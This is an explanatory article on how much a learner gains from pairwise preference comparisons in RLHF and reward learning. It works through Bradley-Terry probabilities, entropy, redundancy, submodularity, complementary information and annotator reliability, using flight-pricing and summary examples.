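# How prior knowledge determines what a learning system gains from preference comparisons

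## What does a preference comparison tell a learner, and what does the learner already know?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from the choices they make. It most often uses comparisons, also called preference queries, in which the system shows a person two options and the person picks the better one. The options might be two clips of a robot moving or two replies from a chatbot. For language models, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) credit it with a central role in landmark models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT.

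Answering a comparison takes a person's time, so it matters how much each answer adds to what is known by the learner, the system that updates its beliefs or weights on the answers. That gain depends on both the pair being compared and the learner. A learner that could have predicted the answer gains little from it. Quantifying the gain requires a model of how people choose and a measure of uncertainty.

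### Why ask for comparisons at all

People can easily recognise some goals that are hard to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is unclear how a programmer would define "a good backflip" as a formula over positions and velocities, and a person cannot easily demonstrate one by controlling the robot. Instead, they let the robot try different movements, watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and marked the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat the flip. They also found that people are far more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

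Written text raises the same difficulty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. The standard automatic measure of a summary, ROUGE, counts overlap with a reference text and tracks human judgement poorly. Training a model to imitate human-written summaries has a different flaw, since the training objective draws no distinction between an invented fact and a harmless synonym. Their answer was to collect 64,832 comparisons between summaries and train on those. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only by imitation, managed 43%. (Part of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries.)

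Comparing two texts is also less work than writing a good one, though this advantage may not appear at first. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) compared the two kinds of data per hour of human labour. Once a model had learned from 5,000–10,000 demonstrations, further comparisons and further demonstrations were about equally effective. Beyond 10,000–20,000 demonstrations, comparisons were far more efficient. Two starting points are too few to establish a general curve, but the result is an early sign that the value of a comparison depends on what the learner already knows.

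### The Bradley-Terry model

Most systems turn the answers into numbers. A reward model is a function that scores options, and engineers fit it so that preferred options score higher. The policy is the model that produces the behaviour or the text, and a further round of training pushes it towards whatever the reward model scores highly. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

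To fit the scores, one needs a rule that connects them to answers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward, or score, of option A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward difference. The person picks A 50% of the time when the difference is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 98% when it is 4. Changing the sign of the difference swaps the probabilities of picking A and B, so at −1 the person picks A 27% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving one player's chance of beating the other.

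The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a learner cannot determine from comparisons alone whether both options are good or both are bad. Researchers fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, set it so that the human-written summaries in their data scored 0 on average.

The formula also allows for noise: a person who likes A better will still sometimes choose B, and this happens more often when the scores are closer. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of the pairs they judged, and the labellers they hired agreed with them on 77%. Some of that disagreement must come from differences in taste rather than mistakes, and a single reward function does not distinguish between them.

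### Prior and posterior

The prior is what the learner believes before it gets an answer, and the posterior is what it believes afterwards. Suppose a learner writes summaries for one reader and considers two hypotheses, that the reader likes brevity or that the reader likes detail. A short summary scores one point above a long one under the first hypothesis and one point below it under the second. The learner has no idea which is true, so its prior is 50/50.

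The reader now sees one of each and picks the short one. Bayes' rule tells the learner to multiply the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of that answer under it, and then to rescale so that the results add up to one:

- Brevity: 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.365
- Detail: 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.135
- Posterior probability of brevity: 0.365 / (0.365 + 0.135) = 0.73

This posterior is the prior for the next question. If the reader picks the short summary again from a new pair with the same gap, the probability of brevity rises to 88%. If the gap had been four points instead of one, a single answer would have raised it to 98%.

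### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty. For something with two possible outcomes, of probability p and 1 − p, it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because a bettor can guess it fairly well already. A coin with two heads has none.

Information gain is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the person's preferences, measured as entropy, when it receives the answer. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the idea, which is older than preference learning, to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed choosing experiments by the information they are expected to yield. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) remark in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that nobody needs to run an experiment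 whose outcome they can already predict exactly. This applies directly to a comparison, which is a small experiment on a person.

In the summary example, the learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the reader. Either answer leaves the learner 73% sure of one hypothesis, with h(0.73) = 0.84 bits of uncertainty remaining. The information gain is therefore only 0.16 bits, even though the learner started with no opinion on the question.

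There is a second route to the same number, and it is the more useful one. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearranged the definition so that it deals in answers rather than preferences:

information gain = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer if the preferences were known

This form is practical because the answer takes only one of two values, while preferences may take thousands of numbers to describe, though estimating the two terms for a large model still requires approximations. The first term measures all the uncertainty about the answer, and the second subtracts the part due to the person's own inconsistency, which would remain even if their preferences were fully known. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, describes the ideal question as one the model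 is uncertain about but the person can answer clearly.

Here is the calculation for three sizes of gap. In each case the learner is evenly split over which option the reader favours.

| Reward difference | Chance the reader picks the favoured option | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if preferences were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 1 bit | 0.84 bits | 0.16 bits |
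| 4 | 98% | 1 bit | 0.13 bits | 0.87 bits |

The learner is equally unable to predict the answer in all three rows, but the information it gains ranges from zero to most of a bit. In the top row, the system asks someone to compare an option with itself. Either reply is equally likely whatever the person's preferences, so the learner gains no information about them.

The table also shows why a two-way answer carries at most one bit. The entropy of such an answer peaks at 1, when the chances are even, and the term to subtract is never negative. (A third permitted reply raises the ceiling. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, and with three possible replies the limit is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.)

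A comparison between two options provides at most one bit of information. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) gives this limit as the reason that learning from comparisons tends to need so much data. In the study, a robot arm learned a variant of mini-golf with eight targets, to which each user had privately assigned the scores 2 to 9. Eight targets can be ranked in 40,320 different orders. A learner that considers every order equally likely needs 15.3 bits to identify the right one, so it would need at least 16 comparisons to be sure of finding it, even if the user never made a mistake. Each method in the study got 15, though the robot did not need the whole order to make a good shot. A learner whose prior knowledge rules out half the orders at the start needs one bit less.

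### Three kinds of prior knowledge

In the summary example, the word "prior" covered only the reader's values. The learner also used knowledge of which summary was shorter and how often a reader who likes short summaries picks the shorter one. Real systems need all three kinds of knowledge, and can be wrong about any one of them separately.

In the narrow sense, the prior is what the learner already knows about this user's values. Bıyık and colleagues represent it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over reward functions. Their process initially assumes that similar shots earn similar rewards, but does not assume which shots the user likes.

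Another kind of prior knowledge covers what the two options are and what they lead to in the world. The mini-golf robot had very little of it. It described each shot by speed and angle and had no information about where the targets were. With a map, it could have treated a choice between two shots as a choice between two targets.

Finally, a learner needs some knowledge of how people answer. The Bradley-Terry formula is one assumption about this, and researchers often amend it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people reply at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make some errors however clear the choice is. With that amendment, a four-point gap yields the expected answer 93% of the time instead of 98%. The learner in the summary example would then finish at 93% confidence instead of 98% after the same choice between the two summaries, because the reply is weaker evidence.

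Language models get some of all three from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The knowledge is stored in the network's weights, and nobody writes it down as a probability distribution over anyone's values. The case for calling this knowledge a prior is stronger for some parts of it than for others.

The learner's prior knowledge most clearly includes knowledge of the options and the world. Liu and colleagues list linguistic patterns, facts and reasoning abilities among what a model acquires in pretraining. The network converts a prompt and a reply into a long list of numbers (4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the simplest reward model is a weighted sum of that list. The learner only needs the comparisons to set the weights, because it already learned what a summary is in pretraining.

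The argument is more of an inference for values and answering habits. People's writing is full of reviews, complaints, advice and quarrels, and a network could hardly predict such text well without learning what people tend to like and how erratically they express it. But this is knowledge of people in general, which may be a good or bad first guess about a particular reader.

All this works like a prior because it shapes the learner's predictions before the first answer and governs how far each answer carries over to new cases. One can ask a pretrained model in words which of two summaries a reader would prefer, and treat the probability it assigns to each reply as a forecast. The prior is less obvious in the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, who added a final layer with random weights to a network already pretrained and then trained to summarise. The reward model's first scores were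 therefore arbitrary. Whatever the network knew about summaries was in its earlier layers, and could help it generalise from the comparisons but could not yet predict one. The policy kept its earlier knowledge more directly, because training penalised it for diverging from the model it started as.

An explicit distribution can still distinguish a reader's indifference from the learner's lack of knowledge, which a single trained network's scores cannot do. Suppose a reward model gives two summaries the same score and so predicts a 50/50 answer. If the reader is indifferent, the comparison has an information gain of zero. If the model has not learned what this reader likes, the gain could be close to a full bit.

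## Why can the same comparison teach one learner much and another nothing?

Suppose a travel assistant wants to find out how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and the true value is one of eight amounts from $5 to $75, in steps of $10. The assistant can ask the traveller to choose between two flights that are identical except that one is an hour shorter and costs more. We assume for now that the traveller never makes a mistake, so someone who values the hour at $45 takes the shorter flight at a surcharge of $40 and refuses it at $50.

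### One question, two learners

A novice considers all eight amounts equally likely, so its uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. It asks whether the traveller would pay $40 more for the shorter flight. Four of the amounts imply a yes and four imply a no, so the two replies are equally likely and either one halves the list. The novice gains 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide.

A second learner has already seen this traveller turn down several cheap upgrades and knows that the amount is $5 or $15. The traveller would refuse to pay $40 in either case, so this learner gains 0 bits from the answer. It still doesn't know which of the two amounts is right, but this question can't help it find out.

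One might conclude that questions in general are worth less to the second learner. A surcharge of $10 reverses the order.

| Surcharge | Amounts that lead to a yes | Gain for the novice | Gain for a learner who knows it is $5 or $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 4 of 8 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| $10 | 7 of 8 | 0.544 bits | 1 bit |

The novice puts the odds of a yes at $10 at seven to one, so it expects to gain only h(1/8) = 0.544 bits from the answer. The informed learner has already narrowed the possibilities to two amounts, and the same question falls between them, so the answer shows which one is correct.

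### How much of the gain prior knowledge removes

The loss follows an exact rule. W is the person's preferences (here, the value of an hour), A is the answer, and K is what the learner knows beforehand. H(A) is the entropy of the answer, and H(A|K) is its average entropy for a learner that knows K. I(A;W) is the information gain.

The rule assumes that the answer depends on K only through W, so someone who already knew the traveller's preferences in full could not predict the answer any better by also learning K. The record of refused upgrades meets this condition because it is relevant to the answer only as evidence of what an hour is worth to the traveller.

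In these symbols the two-term formula of Houlsby and colleagues, first without K and then with it, is

I(A;W) = H(A) − H(A|W)

I(A;W|K) = H(A|K) − H(A|W)

The last term, the person's own noise, is the same in both lines because of the assumption. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves H(A) − H(A|K), which is I(A;K), the information that K carries about the answer. So

I(A;W|K) = I(A;W) − I(A;K)

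Prior knowledge lowers the gain by exactly as much as it already predicts the answer.

The $10 question can be used to check the identity. Let K be the pair of adjacent amounts that contains the true one: $5 or $15, $25 or $35, $45 or $55, or $65 or $75. One time in four, K is the lowest pair, and the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so its entropy is 1 bit. Otherwise the answer is certainly yes. The average entropy of the answer given K is therefore 0.25 bits, and K provides 0.544 − 0.25 = 0.294 bits about the answer. By the identity, the remaining gain is 0.544 − 0.294 = 0.25 bits, which matches the direct count of one bit in one case out of four. For the $40 question, K always determines the answer, so the remaining gain is zero.

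The identity averages over every value K could take. Because I(A;K) is never negative, knowledge cannot raise the gain on average under the assumption, but a particular piece of knowledge can raise it. Learning that the amount is $5 or $15 raises the value of the $10 question from 0.544 bits to 1, because it rules out the six higher amounts that made the novice confident of a yes. Learning that the amount is in one of the other three pairs lowers the value to 0.

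*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026), a study of which measurements to buy first, mainly in hospital testing, proves that when having one observation reduces what a learner gains from another, having the second reduces the gain from the first by the same amount. Here the name of the pair gives a novice 2 bits. After the answer to the $10 question, it gives 1.706 bits on average, which is also a loss of 0.294 bits.

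Two pieces of information are substitutes when having one lowers the worth of the other. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) give the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella: a barometer reading and a look at the sky are each worth less after the other. (Where the assumption fails, two pieces of information can be complements, and knowledge then raises the gain even on average.)

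### Expected and realised information

Information gain is the number of bits a learner can expect from an answer before hearing it. The actual answer may give more or less. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) measures the bits in an error-free answer as −log₂ of the share of the learner's belief that remains afterward. If the novice asks the $10 question and the answer is no, one amount in eight remains, so the answer gives 3 bits. If the answer is yes, seven in eight remain, and it gives 0.19 bits. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is the question's information gain of 0.544 bits.

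The ceiling of one bit per question therefore applies to the expected gain of a learner that picks its questions without knowing the answers. Someone who knows that the traveller's figure is $5 can show the novice the $10 comparison along with its answer, and the novice has nothing left to learn. Mirenzi and Admoni tested this sort of teaching in simulation. A learner whose teacher knew exactly what it had learned needed about half as many rounds as one that chose its own questions. Some of that advantage disappeared when four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, because they used some rounds on pairs whose lessons the learner already knew.

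Now suppose the traveller gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The reply to the $40 question then contains h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of noise, so the novice's gain falls from 1 bit to 0.531. A better-informed learner that is 95% sure the hour is worth less than $40 expects a no with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. It gains h(0.86) − 0.469 = 0.115 bits, about a fifth of the novice's gain. Its gain is small because it can already predict the reply 86% of the time, and even a learner that knew the traveller perfectly could do so only 90% of the time.

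The comparison is close to redundant, but a yes would still have a large effect:

| | Chance of this answer | Belief that the hour is worth more than $40 | Uncertainty about that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | – | 5% | 0.29 bits |
| After a no | 86% | 0.6% | 0.05 bits |
| After a yes | 14% | 32% | 0.91 bits |

The 32% comes from Bayes' rule: 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.14 = 0.32. A second yes would raise the belief to 81% if its chance of error is independent of the first.

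The unexpected answer leaves the learner less certain than it was. The measure is still sound, because uncertainty falls by 0.115 bits on average. But judging a single answer only by the drop in uncertainty would count the more important answer as a loss. An alternative is to measure how far the belief moved, using relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. By that measure, a yes gives 0.53 bits and a no gives 0.05, and the average is again 0.115.

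How much an unexpected answer changes a learner's belief depends on how sure the learner was. If the learner is 99.9% sure that a claim is false, the expected gain is about 0.0025 bits, and an unexpected yes raises its belief in the claim from 0.1% to only 0.9%. If it is 100% sure, no answer changes its belief.

### Ignorance and noise

A flat 10% error rate is convenient but not very realistic, since people waver more over close choices. Suppose instead that the traveller answers reliably unless the surcharge is within $10 of the true value, and otherwise tosses a coin. At $40, a traveller whose figure is $35 or $45 tosses the coin and the rest answer reliably. Here are three learners that all predict a 50% chance of a yes:

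| What the learner knows | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if it knew the preferences | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the eight amounts, equal odds | 1 bit | 0.25 bits | 0.75 bits |
| $35 or $45 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| $5 or $75 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The learner that has narrowed the value to $35 or $45 gains nothing from the answer, because a traveller with either value is equally likely to say yes or no. It would learn more from asking about a surcharge of $30. A traveller at $45 would certainly pay that and one at $35 would pay it half the time, so the learner expects a yes 75% of the time. This answer is more predictable than the first, but it gives the learner 0.31 bits of information on average.

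*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that is learning how fast it should reach for plates. It starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. Asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 would split the range in half, and this would be the ideal question if the person could answer it correctly. But hardly anyone can tell the two movements apart, so the reply is mostly noise.

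Machine-learning researchers call the learner's ignorance epistemic uncertainty and the noise in the answers aleatoric uncertainty. More answers reduce only the first. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, notes that some methods use the gap between two replies' scores. As with the two equally scored summaries earlier, the gap doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present. A common alternative is to train several reward models, or several small scoring layers on one pretrained network, and measure how much their scores differ. If every model scores the two replies about the same, a person's choice between them is probably close to random. If the models disagree about which reply is better, a person's answer could settle which is right. However, models trained on the same data can share an error, which this method would miss.

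Some noise arises because the question forces a choice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models people who must choose between options they cannot tell apart and so sometimes state wrong preferences. Letting them decline to choose turns part of this noise into information. If the traveller can reply "I can't decide" instead of tossing a coin, the novice hears no with probability 3/8, yes with probability 3/8, and "I can't decide" otherwise. The novice's gain on the $40 question rises from 0.75 bits to 1.56. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also found that letting people report indecision made learning dramatically faster in stylised simulations. The simulations do not show whether real people would sometimes choose this reply out of boredom.

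Inattention also affects how much a comparison teaches. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that when attention is low, the information each answer gives about the reward grows with the square of attention. The flight question follows the same pattern. If the traveller reads the question 40% of the time and otherwise answers at random, the novice gains 0.119 bits. Halving that rate to 20% cuts the gain to 0.029 bits, about a quarter as much.

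The paper also proves that a person's answers alone cannot show whether they have weak preferences or are paying little attention. A traveller who picks the shorter flight 60% of the time may be nearly indifferent, or may care a lot but rarely read the questions. So the learner's estimate of the noise, and every estimate of information gain based on it, depends partly on its prior assumptions about the person.

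### Answers that follow from earlier answers

Earlier answers are also prior knowledge, and they can make a later question redundant. The simplest way is through transitivity. If someone's preferences fit a single scale of scores, and they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then they also prefer X to Z.

If the traveller who never errs says no at $10, the learner doesn't need to ask about $40. The traveller prefers the slow flight to the fast one at $10, and anyone prefers the fast flight at $10 to the identical flight at $40, so the traveller must also prefer the slow flight to the fast one at $40. If the answer at $10 is yes, seven amounts remain possible, four of them above $40, and the $40 question is still worth 0.985 bits. Averaged over the two replies, asking about $10 first lowers the value of the $40 question from 1 bit to 0.862.

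The saving grows with the number of options. Three options have six possible orders, so a learner that considers them equally likely starts with 2.585 bits of uncertainty. Suppose it compares X with Y, then the loser with Z, and then the remaining pair. The first answer gives 1 bit and the second gives 0.918 on average. A third of the time, the loser beats Z, and the last answer follows from the first two. Otherwise the last answer gives a full bit, so its average is 0.667. The three figures add up to 2.585.

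Eight options, such as the mini-golf targets described earlier, form 28 pairs, but specifying their full order takes only 15.3 bits. A learner that asked about every pair would collect at least 12.7 bits' worth of answers that it could have worked out from the others. With an efficient sorting procedure, the learner needs at most 16 comparisons and can infer the other 12.

Noise weakens the inference but doesn't eliminate it. If X scores one point above Y and Y one point above Z, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a person will prefer X to Y 73% of the time and X to Z 88% of the time. A learner that knows these scores learns nothing from asking the person to compare X and Z, even though the person will choose Z 12% of the time. A learner that has heard only one answer about X and Y and one about Y and Z doesn't know the scores, so it can still learn from that comparison.

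The inference also assumes that a single scale exists. A hurried traveller might compare one pair of flights on price, the next on duration and a third on the airline, and end up preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that when attention varies between questions, there may be no set of scores that fits the answers, and that the Bradley-Terry fit can even reverse the options' true order. A learner that skips the third question because transitivity predicts its answer will not discover the cycle.

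### Diminishing returns over a series of questions

Two comparisons can overlap even when they aren't logically linked, because questions about similar pairs tend to get the same reply for the same reason. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that if a robot picks a whole batch of questions at once, judging how informative each is on its own, it will pick near-copies of one question, and the answers will largely repeat one another.

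The extreme case is asking the same question several times. If the traveller errs 10% of the time, independently on each occasion, a novice who keeps asking about $40 can expect to gain 0.531 bits from the first answer, 0.211 from the second and 0.120 from the third. Repetition still helps because it averages out the errors. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) distinguishes this independent noise from persistent noise, where the same query always gets the same reply. If the traveller had misread the offer and kept misreading it, the second and third answers would add no information.

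The general property is submodularity, which means that adding an observation to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2012) applies this definition to sets of observations such as readings from temperature sensors around a building. The paper proves that information gain is submodular whenever the observations are independent of one another given the thing to be learned. For comparisons, this condition means that the person's errors on different questions are unrelated.

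The proof reuses the two-term formula. After a set S of earlier answers, the expected information from a new answer A is H(A|S) − H(A|W). The second term is the person's noise and does not depend on S. On average, the first term never rises as S grows, because extra observations never make the answer harder to predict.

This limits the value of one fixed question at different times, but a new question need not yield less than the last. A novice facing an error-free traveller can ask about $40, then $20 or $60 depending on the reply, then the one remaining split, and gain a full bit each time. It then knows the amount and gains nothing from further questions. Bingham proves that the expected gains along such a sequence add up to the total information in the record, so here they cannot exceed the 3 bits the novice lacked at the start.

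Earlier answers lower a question's value on average, but a particular answer can raise it. The $60 question is worth 0.811 bits to the novice before any answers. After a yes at $40 it is worth 1 bit, and after a no it is worth 0, for an average of 0.5. Noisy answers can also raise a question's value. If the traveller says yes and then no to the same $40 question, the learner is back at even odds, and asking a third time is worth 0.531 bits, up from 0.211 for the second.

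Many systems choose questions greedily, asking whichever one has the highest expected gain now without planning ahead. When a learner must choose all its questions before it hears any answers, submodularity guarantees that the greedy method collects at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible set of the same size. In their 2019 paper on easy questions, Bıyık and colleagues relied on submodularity for a guarantee of this kind about their robot's sequence of questions. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, state that the guarantee no longer holds when the learner sees each answer before choosing the next question. They still used the greedy method because it works well in practice.

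A guarantee for that setting needs a stronger property, which Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) describe in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*: the expected benefit of a new test can only decrease as observations come in, whatever they are. Information gain lacks this property, as the $60 question shows. The total probability of the hypotheses a learner has ruled out does have it when answers contain no errors. This bounds the average number of questions for a learner that always splits the remaining probability as evenly as it can. For eight equally likely amounts, the bound is about 3.1 times the best possible average. That is loose, because even splitting finds the amount in three questions and no method can do better.

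A learner that applies Bayes' rule automatically discounts repeated information, but a language model choosing its own questions may not. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) had models score what to find out next, and found that they did not reliably give lower scores to information they already had, even when shown the history of the exchange. The researchers had to tell the models explicitly that repeated information is less valuable.

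## When does knowing more make a comparison more informative?

When prior knowledge bears on the answer only as evidence of what the person wants, it lowers the average gain from a comparison. Much useful knowledge bears on the answer in other ways. Suppose the travel assistant finds an old record in which the traveller chose a 9:00 flight over a 9:30 flight. One flight was faster and cost $40 more, but the record doesn't show which. The traveller knew which flight that was and chose the one they preferred.

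If the 9:00 flight was the faster one, the traveller values an hour at $45 or more. If it was the slower one, the traveller values an hour at $35 or less. The novice considers all eight amounts equally likely and has no idea which flight was faster, so the record doesn't change its beliefs about the amount, and it gains 0 bits. With a timetable, the novice would gain 1 bit from the same record, even though the timetable alone contains no information about the traveller.

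### Substitutes and complements

In *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, the economists Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010) compare what a decision maker can expect to achieve with no information, with either of two signals, and with both. The signals are complements if, in every possible decision, each adds at least as much when the decision maker already has the other as it would alone. They are substitutes if, in every possible decision, each then adds no more than it would alone.

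One of their examples of complements is a set of encrypted enemy messages and the encryption code, which are worthless apart. The flight record and the timetable are complements of the same kind. Another of their examples is a weather forecast and the forecaster's qualifications. The qualifications don't predict tomorrow's weather, but they show how far to trust the forecast.

Chen and Waggoner define complements and substitutes for one decision at a time. In their example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because each is only loosely related to rain but together they show how humid the air is. Measuring signals in bits is a special case of this definition, in which the decision is what probability to state and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome. Börgers and colleagues impose a much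 stricter requirement, and many pairs of signals meet neither of their definitions.

In the purest case of complements, each piece of information is useless without the other, as in the logical operation exclusive-or. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example in which two experts each see the result of a separate fair coin toss and must forecast whether the two results differ. Each expert forecasts 50% whatever their coin shows, so hearing both forecasts doesn't help predict the answer, even though seeing both coins would reveal it.

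Two signals can also be complements when each is informative alone. Börgers and colleagues give the example of two analysts studying a technology company. One learns whether the lead engineer is leaving to start a rival, and the other learns whether the engineer's project is likely to succeed. A departure is bad news for the company if the project is promising, because the rival will have it, but good news if the project is likely to fail. For signals with two possible readings about a question with two possible answers, they prove that signals can be complements in this way only if two readings that each point towards one answer point away from it, or cancel out, when combined.

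A learner that picks its questions greedily can miss complements. Suppose the assistant has a table of past choices with one column for the faster flights and one for the slower, but the headings are missing. A row with a $40 surcharge and a row with a $60 surcharge each give the novice 0 bits alone. Together they give 0.811 bits, because the traveller switches columns between them only if an hour is worth $45 or $55. A learner that scores rows one at a time would have no reason to read either. The guarantee that greedy selection collects 63% of the available information doesn't apply here, because both rows depend on the missing headings and so are not independent given the traveller's preferences. Chen and Waggoner prove that when signals are complements, no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result unless it evaluates exponentially many combinations.

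### The extra term

The redundancy identity assumed that K, the learner's prior knowledge, would not help someone who already knew the preferences W to predict the answer A. Without that assumption, there is one more term:

I(A;W|K) = I(A;W) − I(A;K) + I(A;K|W)

The new term is H(A|W) − H(A|W,K), the amount by which K makes the answer more predictable to someone who already knows all of the traveller's preferences. That observer has nothing left to learn about what the traveller wants, so whatever K adds must be about how the traveller's preferences lead to answers, which helps in interpreting the answer.

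For the flight record at a $40 surcharge, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1, so the gain with the timetable is 1 bit. At a surcharge of $10, both effects appear. The novice expects the traveller to take the faster flight seven times in eight, so the timetable partly predicts the choice, and I(A;K) is 1 − 0.544 = 0.456 bits. The gain is 0 − 0.456 + 1 = 0.544 bits. Without the timetable, the learner can still use the record, but only to learn about the flights, since the traveller probably chose the faster one.

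A learner that partly knows how to interpret the answer gets part of the gain. If it is 90% sure which flight was faster, it gains 0.531 bits from the $40 choice, the same amount as if it had the timetable and the traveller erred 10% of the time.

The forecaster's qualifications correspond to a person's reliability, which may be unknown. Suppose the traveller is equally likely to answer perfectly or at random, and the novice knows everything about the flights when it asks the $40 question. If it can't tell which kind of traveller is answering, it expects a correct answer 75% of the time and gains 1 − h(0.75) = 0.189 bits. If it can tell, it gains 1 bit from the reliable traveller and 0 from the other, or 0.5 bits on average. The difference of 0.311 bits is I(A;K|W).

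Börgers and colleagues point out that complements of this second kind are fragile under their strict definition. Suppose careful people also value their time slightly more. An assistant that is almost indifferent between two bookings could then choose between them just by knowing how careful the traveller is. If the traveller's answer is already strong enough to settle the booking, knowing their carefulness adds nothing, so the answer and the carefulness are not complements for that decision. They are still complements when measured in bits, because a slight link between carefulness and preferences changes the terms of the identity only slightly.

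### What differs between the options

The timetable problem arises whenever a reward model lacks the features on which two options differ. Liu and colleagues give the formula for how much an answer reveals about the weights a simple reward model puts on its features. For a single feature, it is p(1 − p)δ², where p is the predicted chance of the answer and δ is the difference between the two options on that feature. This quantity is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the chance of each answer responds to a small change in the weight. At p = 0.5, doubling the difference quadruples the information, and if the difference is zero, the answer gives no information about the weight.

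If two chatbot replies are the same length but one contains a factual error, a reward model whose only feature is length can't distinguish them, so it learns nothing from a person's choice between them. A model that also has a feature for accuracy can use the same choice as evidence of how much the person cares about errors. If the replies also differ in length, the first model will wrongly attribute to length a choice that the person based on accuracy.

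### Who is answering

Researchers often describe an annotator's reliability with a number β that multiplies the reward difference d in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the annotator picks the better option with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)). An annotator with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better option.

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, use an example with three professors who judge which kinds of research paper are relevant. Their β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. Applied papers score 8 for relevance and theory papers score 1. Consider a learner that knows the gap is seven points but not which kind of paper is ahead:

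| How the learner gets its answer | Information gain |
|---|---|
| From a random professor, unnamed | 0.09 bits |
| From a random professor, named | 0.33 bits on average |
| From the professor with a β of 50 | 1 bit |

Knowing who answered nearly quadruples the gain, and choosing who answers triples it again. Freedman and colleagues built a system that decides at each step whether to act on what it knows or pay a teacher for an answer, and which teacher to ask. In simulations, it did better than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, and better than a version that could not choose among the teachers. All the teachers here want the same thing and differ only in reliability and price.

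*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a less reliable annotator can teach a learner more than a reliable one, because the frequency of their mistakes reveals how close the options are. Suppose a learner already knows that A is better than B and wants to know whether the gap is one point or four. A perfect annotator picks A either way, which the learner already knew, so the answer adds nothing. An annotator with a β of 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is one point and 98% if it is four, so each answer gives the learner an average of 0.11 bits. The paper's method, which picks whichever annotator should most improve the learner's estimate, outperformed always asking the most reliable one.

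That result depends on the learner knowing each annotator's β beforehand, because it cannot tell from one person's answers alone whether the person was careless or the choice was close. If several annotators have the same preferences, the learner can at least infer their relative reliability from their answers, and Freedman and colleagues describe a way to estimate β from data. A single β for each annotator may also be too crude, since Liu and colleagues note that the same annotator can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. They describe a method that accounts for this and chooses the comparison and the annotator together.

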